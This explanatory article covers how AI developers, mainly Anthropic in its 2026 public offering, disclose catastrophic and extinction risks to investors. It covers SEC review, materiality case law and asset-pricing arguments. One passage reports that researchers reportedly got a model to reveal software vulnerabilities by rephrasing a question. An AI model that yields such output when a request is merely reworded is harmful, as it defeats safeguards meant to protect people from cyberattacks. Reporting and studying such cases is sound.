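# Disclosing catastrophic and low-probability AI risks in company reports

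## What catastrophic-risk disclosure is and who asks for it

Catastrophic-risk disclosure is what a company tells outsiders about the chance that its products or operations will contribute to a very large disaster. It became a pressing practical problem for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when three of them moved to sell shares to the public. A company selling shares in a technology that, by its own account, could endanger humanity has to decide how much to tell buyers about the danger and whether to give a probability.

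The main case is Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warns investors in its offering document of “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity” and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic damage. Existential risk is narrower and covers only the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. An engineered virus that killed two million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

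The quoted phrase is a warning, meaning a statement that something could happen. An estimate also gives the likelihood, as a number, a range or a verbal level such as "low". Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's warning would be true whether the chance were one in a million or one in four, so a buyer who reads only the warning cannot tell which the company has in mind. The estimate is more informative but easier to attack, because critics can ask what it is based on and whether colleagues privately believe something else. Amodei's figure, as Nolan reports it, also has no time limit, so a buyer who plans to hold the shares for five years cannot tell how likely the catastrophe is within that period.

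### The documents, and what the regulator checks

In the United States, a company that offers securities must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. The SEC lists private offerings to a limited number of investors among the common exemptions, and private funding rounds had financed Anthropic up to this point. Selling to the general public requires a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. *Registration Statement*, a glossary entry by the law firm Orrick, divides the filing into two parts. Part I is the prospectus, the selling document that describes the company's business, finances, management and risks. The company must deliver it to everyone who is offered or buys the shares. Part II contains exhibits and other material that the company files with the SEC but need not send to investors.

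Companies publish drafts of a prospectus before the final version. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, left the price and number of shares blank, and its cover carried a notice that the information was incomplete and could change. Nobody could buy the offered shares until the registration took effect.

The most relevant parts of the prospectus are the risk factors, which tell investors what could harm the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of them in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus; SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, had 38 pages out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing with which Meta went public. Length is weak evidence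 of candour, though, because companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in initial public offerings (IPOs) at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Most of Anthropic's 93 pages concern matters such as computing contracts, competition and staff, as well as catastrophic risks.

Once a company has listed, it must keep disclosing its risks. It files an annual report on Form 10-K and shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and both have a place for risk factors. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the accuracy of these reports. A warning that Anthropic's lawyers drafted for October 2026 therefore has to be reviewed every few months against what the company's models have done since.

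The SEC reviews company filings but does not guarantee that their disclosures are complete or accurate. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes how its Division of Corporation Finance selects filings and checks them for conflicts with the rules and for disclosure that looks materially deficient in explanation or clarity. A review can cover the whole filing, only the financial statements, or a single issue. Staff may send comments, which the company answers by letter and, where needed, by amending the filing. Once it has resolved all the comments, the company can ask the SEC to declare the registration effective. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and the company and the people who helped prepare the filing remain responsible for its completeness and accuracy. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries a standard notice that no regulator has approved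 the securities or judged the document's accuracy, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

So an effective registration is not evidence that the SEC agrees with Anthropic about existential risk, or that anyone there has tested the claim. The SEC's comment letters and Anthropic's answers may show whether staff asked about it. The SEC publishes this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means about 17 December 2026 at the earliest.

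Companies are careful about the wording mostly because investors could sue, and investors have two main ways to do so. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code) lets people who acquired the shares sue the directors and everyone who signed the registration statement, among others. They can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, lets investors who bought or sold sue over a materially false or misleading statement in connection with trading in any security, wherever the company made it, but they have to show that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless.

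Both routes depend on the word "material", which means, roughly, important enough that a reasonable investor would probably want the information when deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. Section 11 applies to the version of the registration statement in force on 18 November, when Anthropic's registration took effect, so the October draft matters only where its wording survived. Section 11 does not cover a message that Amodei issued after trading began. In that message, as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised that Anthropic would take “as long as is necessary” to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. A shareholder who claimed that Amodei knew this was false when he wrote it would naturally sue under Rule 10b-5.

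### Two audiences

All of these disclosure requirements exist for people who buy and sell shares. The SEC says registration is meant to give investors the information to make their own judgment, instead of having the government judge for them. A second audience, which has no shares, consists of the people an AI disaster could hurt and the officials whose job is to protect them. Developers report to this audience under AI safety laws and through risk reports, in which they assess the dangers of their own models, sometimes without any legal duty to do so.

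The audiences overlap but want different things, as the example of insurance shows. Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and possibly even the whole insurance industry, could cover, CBS News reported. If Anthropic had to pay for such an incident, the claims would come out of its own assets and its shares could become worthless, but shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares. At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Suppose Anthropic were liable for all the damage from an accident. Someone who owns Anthropic shares and nothing else would lose the same amount whether the damage was $2 trillion or $20 trillion. For everyone else, the larger accident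 would be ten times worse, and in both cases much of the damage would go uncompensated.

A safety regulator reading the same passage would want to know how likely such an incident is, how bad it could get, and what the company is doing to prevent it. Risk factors are a poor source for the last of these because, according to the SEC's guide to annual reports, the section in practice focuses on the risks themselves and not on how the company addresses them. Even the harms it describes tend to be framed as harms to the business. Ortutay quotes a passage on the possibility that Anthropic's models will improve faster than its safety measures. The consequences it lists are safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, which “could adversely affect our business.” That framing is reasonable for investors but would be strange in a report to a public health agency.

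Conversely, investors care about events in which nobody gets hurt. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times in *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* that the more immediate question was what “model misbehavior” means for whether AI companies can scale. If a model behaves badly in a test and its release is delayed by six months, that may be a minor matter for public safety, and perhaps even a sign that the testing works. But the delay could be serious for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

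The distinction between investors and the public is somewhat less clear at Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Many members of the public are also potential shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the offering at a record $81.3 billion, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors. Those investors get little say in how Anthropic handles the danger, because the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects four of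 the seven directors. A small investor who finds the risk unacceptable can sell or decline to buy, and the prospectus is useful mainly for that decision.

Writing for two audiences also creates a risk for the company. Its prospectus and published risk report are both public, so lawyers for disappointed shareholders can compare them and look for a danger that appears in the report but that the prospectus omits or describes more mildly.

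### The listings of 2026

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in a February merger according to Investing News Network's *SpaceX's Bold US$135 IPO Price Aims for US$1.77T Valuation* (2026), was the first to go public. It raised $75 billion in its initial public offering on 11 June, with trading due to start the next day. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also filed papers with the SEC, according to Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Their filings were confidential drafts, which SEC staff can comment on before the public can read them.

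Before Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, the Los Angeles Times described a draft that had circulated among investors, in which 80 of the 261 pages were about risk. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* described the public filing as the first by one of the standalone companies leading the race to build advanced AI. xAI had already reached the market, but as one division of a rocket and satellite business. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add third-quarter results, and on 10 November it set a price range of $70 to $78. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the registration was effective and the price was $83. Trading opened the next day at $111.50. Ordinary investors had the public version for a little over three weeks before the sale.

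The price was above the range, so the warnings did not stop the offering. The weight buyers gave them is much harder to judge, because the same prospectus reported very fast revenue growth.

OpenAI has postponed its listing, and the reported reasons have changed. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported in June that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was holding out for a higher valuation. In September, Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported Altman saying, in the context of safety, that the company would not rush to go public. The two explanations are compatible, and the reporting does not establish how much each counted. Money has since become a more visible constraint. On 1 December, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was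 struggling to close a private funding round and now aimed to list in the first half of 2027. A Wall Street Journal report from early December, carried in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, still called the listing only "potential" and put Anthropic's shares 45% above their offering price, after a period below it. While OpenAI's filing remains confidential, outsiders cannot compare its warnings with Anthropic's.

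## Deciding whether a rare event is material

Under Section 11 and Rule 10b-5, a company can be liable for an omission only if the omitted information is material, so a company deciding whether to warn investors about a rare disaster has to start with materiality. This is difficult to judge for a contingent event, one that may or may not happen, because its importance to an investor depends on both how likely it is and how bad it would be.

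A hypothetical AI developer is worth $1.5 trillion. Its finance staff expect that if criminals used its model for a large attack on banks and hospitals, the company would lose $300 billion, a fifth of its value, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Everyone accepts that figure, but the product team puts the chance of such an attack at 0.1% a year, the security team at 1%, and an outside expert at 10%. The company has to decide what to tell investors before anyone knows which estimate is right.

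### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The standard definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from its founder and his family and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about how much control National had over TSC and how good the terms were. An appeals court largely sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

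The Supreme Court thought "might" was too low a standard, because managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information" and leave them worse informed. It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must matter in the shareholder's deliberations or, as the Court also put it, significantly alter the "total mix" of information available, but it need not be one that would have changed the vote. The Court later extended the standard from voting to buying and selling shares. In March 2024, John White, a former head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, told an SEC advisory committee that these definitions were still the law and stressed that the standard was "would" and not "could", according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance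 on Materiality*.

The "likelihood" in this standard refers to how likely a reasonable investor is to care about the risk, not how likely the event is to happen. An attack with a 1% chance of happening can be material if a reasonable investor would very probably care about that chance.

The "total mix" matters because investors already know a good deal. Northway complained that the joint statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The statement did disclose National's 34% stake and its five nominees, so the U.S. Supreme Court would not call the missing detail so obviously important that a judge could decide the question without a trial. For the AI developer, a sentence warning that criminals can misuse AI probably adds little to what investors have read in the newspapers. Disclosing that the developer's own testers had got the model to break into a replica of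 a bank's network would add much more, because outsiders could not have known it.

The Court also dealt with facts that point towards a disputed conclusion. Nobody was sure whether National controlled TSC, but the Court wrote that leaving out the 34% stake and the five nominees would have been misleading either way. By analogy, the developer could owe investors the test result even if its staff disagree about whether it means the chance is 0.1% or 10%.

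### Weighing likelihood against size

TSC's shareholders were deciding on a deal that had already been proposed. The rule for events that may never happen is usually called the probability-magnitude test. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set it out in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), a case about a mine.

In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled its first test hole near Timmins, Ontario. Its chief geologist estimated by eye that the core averaged 1.15% copper and 8.64% zinc over 599 feet. Five experts who testified for the defence, one of them a defendant, had never seen or heard of a comparable first hole in that kind of deposit. The company wanted to buy the surrounding land, so its president ordered secrecy, and the crew hid the hole and deliberately drilled a barren one nearby. Several people who knew the results, and others they had apparently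 tipped off, raised their combined holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235 and acquired 12,300 calls (short-term options to buy shares at a fixed price). The shares closed at about $17 on the day drilling began and about $36 on the day in April 1964 when the company announced at least 25 million tons of ore, and they reached $58 a month later.

The trial judge decided that one drill core was too remote from a working mine to be material. The Second Circuit reversed him. It held that whether an event is material depends on balancing its "indicated probability" against its "anticipated magnitude", in light of everything else the company does. One core did not prove that there was a mine, but the judges thought the chance of a mine that large was surely "more than marginal", and that a reasonable investor would have wanted to know about it. They did not give a percentage for "marginal".

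The court judged how important the core had seemed at the time by looking at the insiders' own trades. Some of them had never before bought calls, or even the company's shares. For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence might be an unusual insurance purchase, a sudden increase in security spending, or share sales by executives who had seen the test results.

The judges also wrote that insiders who want to trade don't have to share their "educated guesses or predictions" with the public, only the basic facts outsiders need to make their own predictions. By that reasoning, the break-in during testing is a basic fact, while the security team's 1% estimate is closer to an educated guess. But the judges were discussing insider trading, not prospectuses, so the remark only weakly supports keeping the estimate private.

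Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the same balance for merger talks in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Officers and directors of Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or that it knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued on the grounds that the denials had kept the price down.

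Basic argued for a clear rule, already used by some appeals courts, that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides have agreed in principle on price and structure. The rule's supporters said that early talks often collapse, so news of them could raise false hopes. The Court answered that investors can understand that a deal may fall through, and quoted a lower court's complaint that making this argument meant treating them as “nitwits”. Supporters also said that companies need secrecy to negotiate. The Court considered that relevant to when a company has a duty to speak, but not to whether the information is important. It also did not think that making decisions easier for managers was a reason to ignore the purpose of the law.

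More generally, the Court thought that any rule that makes one fact decisive is bound to cover too much or too little. The rule Basic argued for would have let a company lie about its negotiations until it reached an agreement. All six justices who took part agreed on this point, and in *Matrixx*, a 2011 case about drug side effects, the Court also refused to make statistical significance a bright line. The same objection would apply if an AI developer treated misuse as material only after a real attack, or only when its probability exceeded 1% a year.

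The Court described kinds of relevant evidence rather than setting a fixed threshold. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations help to show how probable a merger is. The size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price help to show how much it matters. The AI developer could assemble similar evidence. Past misuse of its models, test results and board discussions would help to show how probable the event is, while its exposure to lawsuits and dependence on nervous customers would help to show how much it matters.

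Basic offers only limited guidance on AI risks. The Court sent the case back without ruling on whether the merger talks were material, so it never showed the result of weighing probability against magnitude. It also limited its ruling to mergers and expressly left aside other uncertain information, such as earnings forecasts. Applying the test to an AI disaster therefore extends it, but the extension is fairly safe because the Second Circuit had already stated the test for events in general and applied it to a mine. The Court also noted that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to speak. A company can therefore leave out a material risk if no filing item requires it and the omission does not make its other statements misleading.

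In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court cited two appeals decisions that reached opposite results. In *SEC v. Shapiro* (1974), the Second Circuit found merger negotiations material even though the merger was not yet probable, because it promised a very substantial increase in earnings per share. In *Susquehanna Corp. v. Pan American Sulphur Co.* (1970), the Fifth Circuit found immaterial a one-sided offer to negotiate that the target never acknowledged and that was repudiated two days later. An event can evidently be material even if it is less likely than not, but a proposal with almost no prospects may not be. The AI developer's three estimates fall somewhere in the wide range between those cases. Judges also have decades of experience with mergers but no comparable experience with AI-enabled attacks.

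### What the arithmetic can and cannot settle

The natural way to combine likelihood and size is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. For the developer, with its $300 billion attack, the results are:

| Chance of an attack per year | Expected loss per year | Share of company value | Chance of at least one attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.3 billion | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1% | $3 billion | 0.2% | 10% |
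| 10% | $30 billion | 2% | 65% |

(The last column assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year's luck does not affect the next.)

The expected loss is smaller than an ordinary day's movement in the share price if the product team is right, but if the outside expert is right, someone who holds the shares for a decade will probably see an attack. Whether the risk is material therefore depends almost entirely on the disputed probability. Multiplying the probability by the size of the loss cannot settle the dispute, because a hundredfold disagreement about the probability produces a hundredfold disagreement about the expected loss.

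Basic requires balancing an event's probability against its magnitude, not applying an expected-value formula. The Court quoted an advisory committee's advice to the SEC that materiality can't be reduced to a numerical formula, and added that judges should heed it too. Expected loss alone is a poor guide because many investors would regard a certain bill for $3 billion very differently from a 1% chance of losing $300 billion, even though the expected cost is the same. The bill is an ordinary expense for a company of this size, while the larger loss could take a fifth of somebody's retirement savings. A formula would also need a cut-off, such as 0.2% of the company's value, which is the kind of bright line the Court rejected in Basic.

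Accountants have long presumed that an error of less than 5% is immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff considered a company whose mistakes overstated its net income by 4%, and concluded that the company and its auditor could not simply assume the errors were immaterial. The staff accept 5% as a first step, but the company must then consider the circumstances, because a small error can turn a loss into a profit, hide a missed forecast, conceal an unlawful transaction or increase the managers' pay. The staff issued the bulletin because, according to the SEC's announcement, some companies were increasingly using supposedly "immaterial" adjustments to manage the earnings they reported.

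Acito, Burks and Johnson's *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* examines correspondence in which managers defended their materiality judgments to SEC staff. In most of the cases, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a large margin. So in practice, whether an error is above or below 5% does not settle whether it is material.

The rule works even less well for a contingent event. Suppose the AI developer applied it to its market value. The attack would cost 20% of that value, so judged by size it is material at any probability, even one in a billion. Judged by expected loss, it is material only if its annual probability is at least 25%, the point at which the expected loss reaches $75 billion a year, or 5% of market value. The outside expert's 10% estimate would then make the attack immaterial, which cannot be right, because 10% a year implies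 a 65% chance of losing a fifth of the company's value within ten years.

Two of the bulletin's considerations are more useful here than its discussion of percentages. The first is how precisely a figure can be estimated. An error that would be serious in a figure for unpaid bills may be trivial in a figure for future lawsuits, so the developer has no reason to worry about whether its estimate should be 0.9% or 1.1%. The second is that a company should take into account any significant market reaction it expects a known error to cause. By the same logic, if the developer's managers are withholding the security team's estimate because they think it would make the share price fall sharply, that expectation is some evidence that the estimate is material.

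The bulletin sets out the views of SEC staff and is not a Commission rule. It covers misstatements in financial statements, and a footnote leaves open whether events can be material to investors for non-financial reasons. For AI risks, it is mainly useful as an argument against treating any percentage as decisive.

### Very remote disasters

None of these judgments sets a minimum probability for an event to be material. In Basic, the Court endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's reasoning in an earlier Second Circuit case that a merger in which a small company is bought out is the most important event in its life, "to wit, its death". Information about such a merger can therefore become material earlier than information about lesser deals, even though most such talks fail. On this reasoning, a larger event can be material at a lower probability. The test doesn't limit this reasoning, so a large enough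 event could be material however unlikely it is. Companies would then have to warn investors about asteroids and supervolcanoes, and investors would receive too much information, as the Court feared in TSC, though for a different reason.

Shareholders, however, can lose no more than the value of their shares. If the developer has a one-in-a-million chance of total ruin each year, their expected annual loss is $1.5 million, or one millionth of the company's value, however large the disaster. The lack of a minimum probability is therefore less serious than it looks, at least where investors care only about their money. Human extinction is a special case because investors would lose more than their shares. The limit on losses also leaves many cases unclear. A 0.1% annual chance of total ruin has an expected loss of $1.5 billion, and the judgments do not establish whether that is enough to be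 material.

The "total mix" test also excludes some remote risks, much as a minimum probability would. Investors already know about asteroids, and a software company has no special insight into them. But an AI developer knows more than investors do about what its models can do, and its decisions affect how likely an attack is. Two disasters with the same tiny probability can therefore differ in materiality.

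### Harm to people who own no shares

The same ceiling creates a larger problem for everyone else, whose losses count only to the extent that they hurt the company through liability, lost sales or regulation. Suppose the attack does $5 trillion of damage to banks, hospitals and their customers, and the developer's investors lose $300 billion. Only the investors' $300 billion counts toward materiality.

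How much of the harm falls on investors depends partly on the law. Suppose that $120 billion of the $300 billion loss is legal claims, $100 billion is lost sales and $80 billion is the cost of new regulation. If legislators decide that developers are not liable when criminals misuse their models, the investors' loss falls to $180 billion. At the security team's estimate of a 1% chance a year, the expected loss falls from $3 billion to $1.8 billion a year. The attack becomes less material, even though the hospitals are no safer and their patients can no longer sue the developer. If legislators instead made developers pay for all the damage, the investors' loss would rise until it wiped out the company. The case for disclosure would then be much stronger, although the danger to the public would be the same.

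A disaster that does enormous harm to the public could be barely material to shareholders, especially if nobody can trace it to a particular company. If investigators never find out which model the attackers used, the model's developer may lose nothing, or may share the cost of tighter rules with its competitors.

There is some room to read materiality more broadly. The Second Circuit counted as material not only facts that affect a company's probable future but also facts that "may affect the desire of investors to buy, sell, or hold" its securities, and some people would not want to own a company that endangers hospitals even if it never had to pay. Since TSC, though, a court would have to find it substantially likely that a reasonable investor would care, not just that a few investors might. A disaster would also hurt investors who own shares in the whole market, through their bank and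 hospital stocks, but in these judgments the courts refer to the value of the company's own securities, not the investor's other holdings. For now, the materiality test probably won't lead companies to disclose how dangerous a model is to the public.

### Judging the probability afterwards

Courts usually consider whether a risk was material after something has gone wrong, when everyone knows the outcome and it is hard to reconstruct how likely the event seemed beforehand.

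Psychologists call the resulting error hindsight bias. In experiments that began with Baruch Fischhoff's in the 1970s, people read an account of a past situation and judged how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had learned the outcome rated it as more probable than those who had not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know. Later experiments found the same tendency in sitting judges. In the AI developer's case, a judge with this bias could believe that a risk the company honestly estimated at 0.1% had been closer to 10%, and so conclude that the company plainly should have disclosed a risk it could reasonably leave out.

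Some of that shift is justified. If someone first thought the product team's 0.1% and the outside expert's 10% were equally likely to be right, and an attack then happened within a year, they should become about 99% confident in the expert's estimate, because an attack is a hundred times more probable under it. But the company did not have that evidence when it wrote its prospectus. The Texas Gulf Sulphur test depends on the probability "indicated" at the time, so a company can be blameless under it even if its estimate later turns out to have been far too low.

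The trial judge in Texas Gulf Sulphur gave the risk of hindsight as a reason to apply materiality conservatively. The Second Circuit would not accept that if it meant considering only cautious investors, since speculators can be reasonable too. Its reliance on the insiders' purchases was a better safeguard against hindsight, because the insiders had bought before anyone knew how large the deposit was. Yet the court also quoted a trade paper that called the first hole “one of the most impressive drill holes completed in modern times” on the day the company announced the strike, after several more holes had confirmed the ore.

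The AI developer's best protection is a dated record, made before any attack, of each estimate and the reasons for it. This record would help a company that had honestly estimated the probability at 0.1%, but would hurt one whose managers had accepted the 10% estimate and still left the attack out of the prospectus.

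## Whether the chance of human extinction matters to an investment decision

Most of the dangers in Anthropic's prospectus could hurt its shares without affecting other investments, but human extinction would affect every investment. This is the basis of an argument that a company doesn't need to warn investors about extinction, because every asset would pay nothing if everyone died, so the risk gives nobody a reason to prefer one investment to another.

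Suppose that a share will pay $200 next year and a bond will pay $110, provided humanity survives. With a 10% chance of extinction, the share's expected value falls to $180 and the bond's to $99. Both lose a tenth of their value, so the share is still worth 1.82 times as much as the bond, and an investor who preferred it before hearing about the risk should still prefer it. Zvi Mowshowitz applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's securities in his newsletter, thezvi, noting that if the company kills everyone, its stock and its bonds "perform identically". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had put the odds of extinction from AI above 10%.

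In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) derive a general version. In standard finance theory, you price an asset by multiplying what it pays in each possible future by how much investors value an extra dollar in that future, then averaging over all futures. A dollar is worth nothing to anyone in a future without people, so those futures add nothing to any asset's price. The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date therefore depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives.

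The condition about dates matters for a company like Anthropic, whose investors are mostly paying for profits that are years away. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% a year, and the share pays its $200 in twenty years while the bond pays its $110 in one. Ignoring ordinary interest, the bond is worth $108.90 and the share about $163.60, because humanity has to survive much longer for the share to pay. The ratio of the share's value to the bond's falls from 1.82, with no risk of extinction, to 1.50.

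The risk can also change what investors should expect if humanity survives. AI shares should do best if AI becomes very powerful, which may also be when it is most likely to kill everyone. Suppose powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving within the year, and the share pays $300 if it does and $100 if it doesn't, so its expected payout is still $200. If powerful AI would have a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, the overall chance of extinction is again 10%. The share is then worth $170 and the bond $99, so the share has lost 15% of its value and the bond only 10%.

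*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which people buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. In the model, a higher chance of extinction reduces the premium they pay for those shares. The paper is weak support because AI agents generated everything except the preface, where Chen reports errors, including in how the model handles extinction. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on the paper. Equal payoffs are a reasonable approximation for comparing two AI developers, but a poor one for comparing an AI developer with a short-term government bond.

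Ervine (2026) raised a practical version of the argument in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator’s ‘Judgment Day’?*, a post on a securities-law blog. Ervine pointed out that risk factors exist partly to protect companies from lawsuits and asked who could sue after an extinction. Nobody could, but investors can sue long before one. Suppose a company's directors privately put the chance of extinction at 20% and leave it out of the prospectus, and an employee leaks the figure a year later. If the leak alarms customers and regulators and the shares fall by a third, the investors who lost money could sue. Ervine also thought that silence would look strange, since the companies' chief executives had speculated about the risk in public. A prospectus that said only that AI could transform the world for the better would be one-sided.

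### Saving, spending and interest rates

People choose between a share and a bond only once they have decided to invest the money rather than spend it, for example on a holiday. The chance of extinction could affect that earlier decision. If Amodei's upper figure of 25% applied to the next thirty years, someone saving for retirement at the end of that period would have a one in four chance of never using the money. Spread evenly over the thirty years, that is a loss of just under 1% a year, comparable to the fee on an expensive fund, which investors do care about.

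If many people reason this way, they save less, and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using this effect to forecast AI. Their starting point is a textbook formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation):

r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how readily people shift spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1%, g at 1% and σ at 1, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk increases ρ because people discount a future they may not live to see. A 5% annual chance of extinction would raise the rate from 2% to about 7%, even with no change in growth.

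The evidence that real interest rates respond to expected growth is better than the evidence that they respond to the risk of extinction. Using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts, with data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth came with a rise of about half a point in real rates on average. But changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates. For extinction, they rely mainly on studies of how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened life expectancy, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The Cold War surveys they review, which compare saving with fear of nuclear war, gave conflicting results.

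In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Later work makes interest rates harder to interpret. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled households competing for wealth before AI takes over most work. This competition alone could push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. But in a second paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

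Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In their simplest model, the average release either reduced expected growth slightly or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome can be either extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs money, and they showed in an earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), that asset prices cannot separate the two in that model. They also list explanations that involve neither outcome, such as AI improving the government's finances and making its debt safer. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from interest rates about how likely other investors think extinction is.

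The saving argument makes extinction relevant to whether to buy Anthropic's shares, but it makes extinction just as relevant to whether to open a savings account. However, Anthropic may know something about the risk that a bank doesn't.

### Disasters with survivors

Chow and colleagues point out that extinction sets the return on both stocks and bonds to minus 100%, whereas lesser disasters affect them differently. Suppose there is instead a 10% chance of an accident that bankrupts the AI developer but not the bond's issuer. The share's expected payoff is then $180 and the bond's is still $110, so the ratio between them falls from 1.82 to 1.64.

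In practice, a company would struggle to separate the risk of extinction from the risk of smaller catastrophes. An AI system that could kill everyone could presumably also kill a million people, so a high estimate for extinction is evidence that smaller catastrophes are likely too. After one of those, the company would still face courts, creditors and angry voters. Some legal costs can come before any catastrophe. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

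Governments can also act on fear alone. In June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays media reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor, and dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal for any model built to write secure code.

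That dispute was about hacking. Officials who believed that a company had a 10% chance of ending humanity would presumably go further, and might close it or take it over. Chow and colleagues discuss nationalisation for a different reason, as a way for a government to spread the benefits of AI that works well. Either way, a shareholder who received no compensation would have a share that pays nothing and a bond that pays in full. This is probably the most concrete reason for investors to care about extinction estimates, because officials can act on an estimate whether or not it is correct.

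### Investors who want more than returns

Some people would refuse to own shares in a company that they thought might end humanity, even if the shares were certain to make them money, much as others refuse to own tobacco shares. Their refusal would probably change little, because when investors want more shares than an offering contains, someone else buys the ones they refuse. But materiality depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor's decision, regardless of whether that decision has any wider effect.

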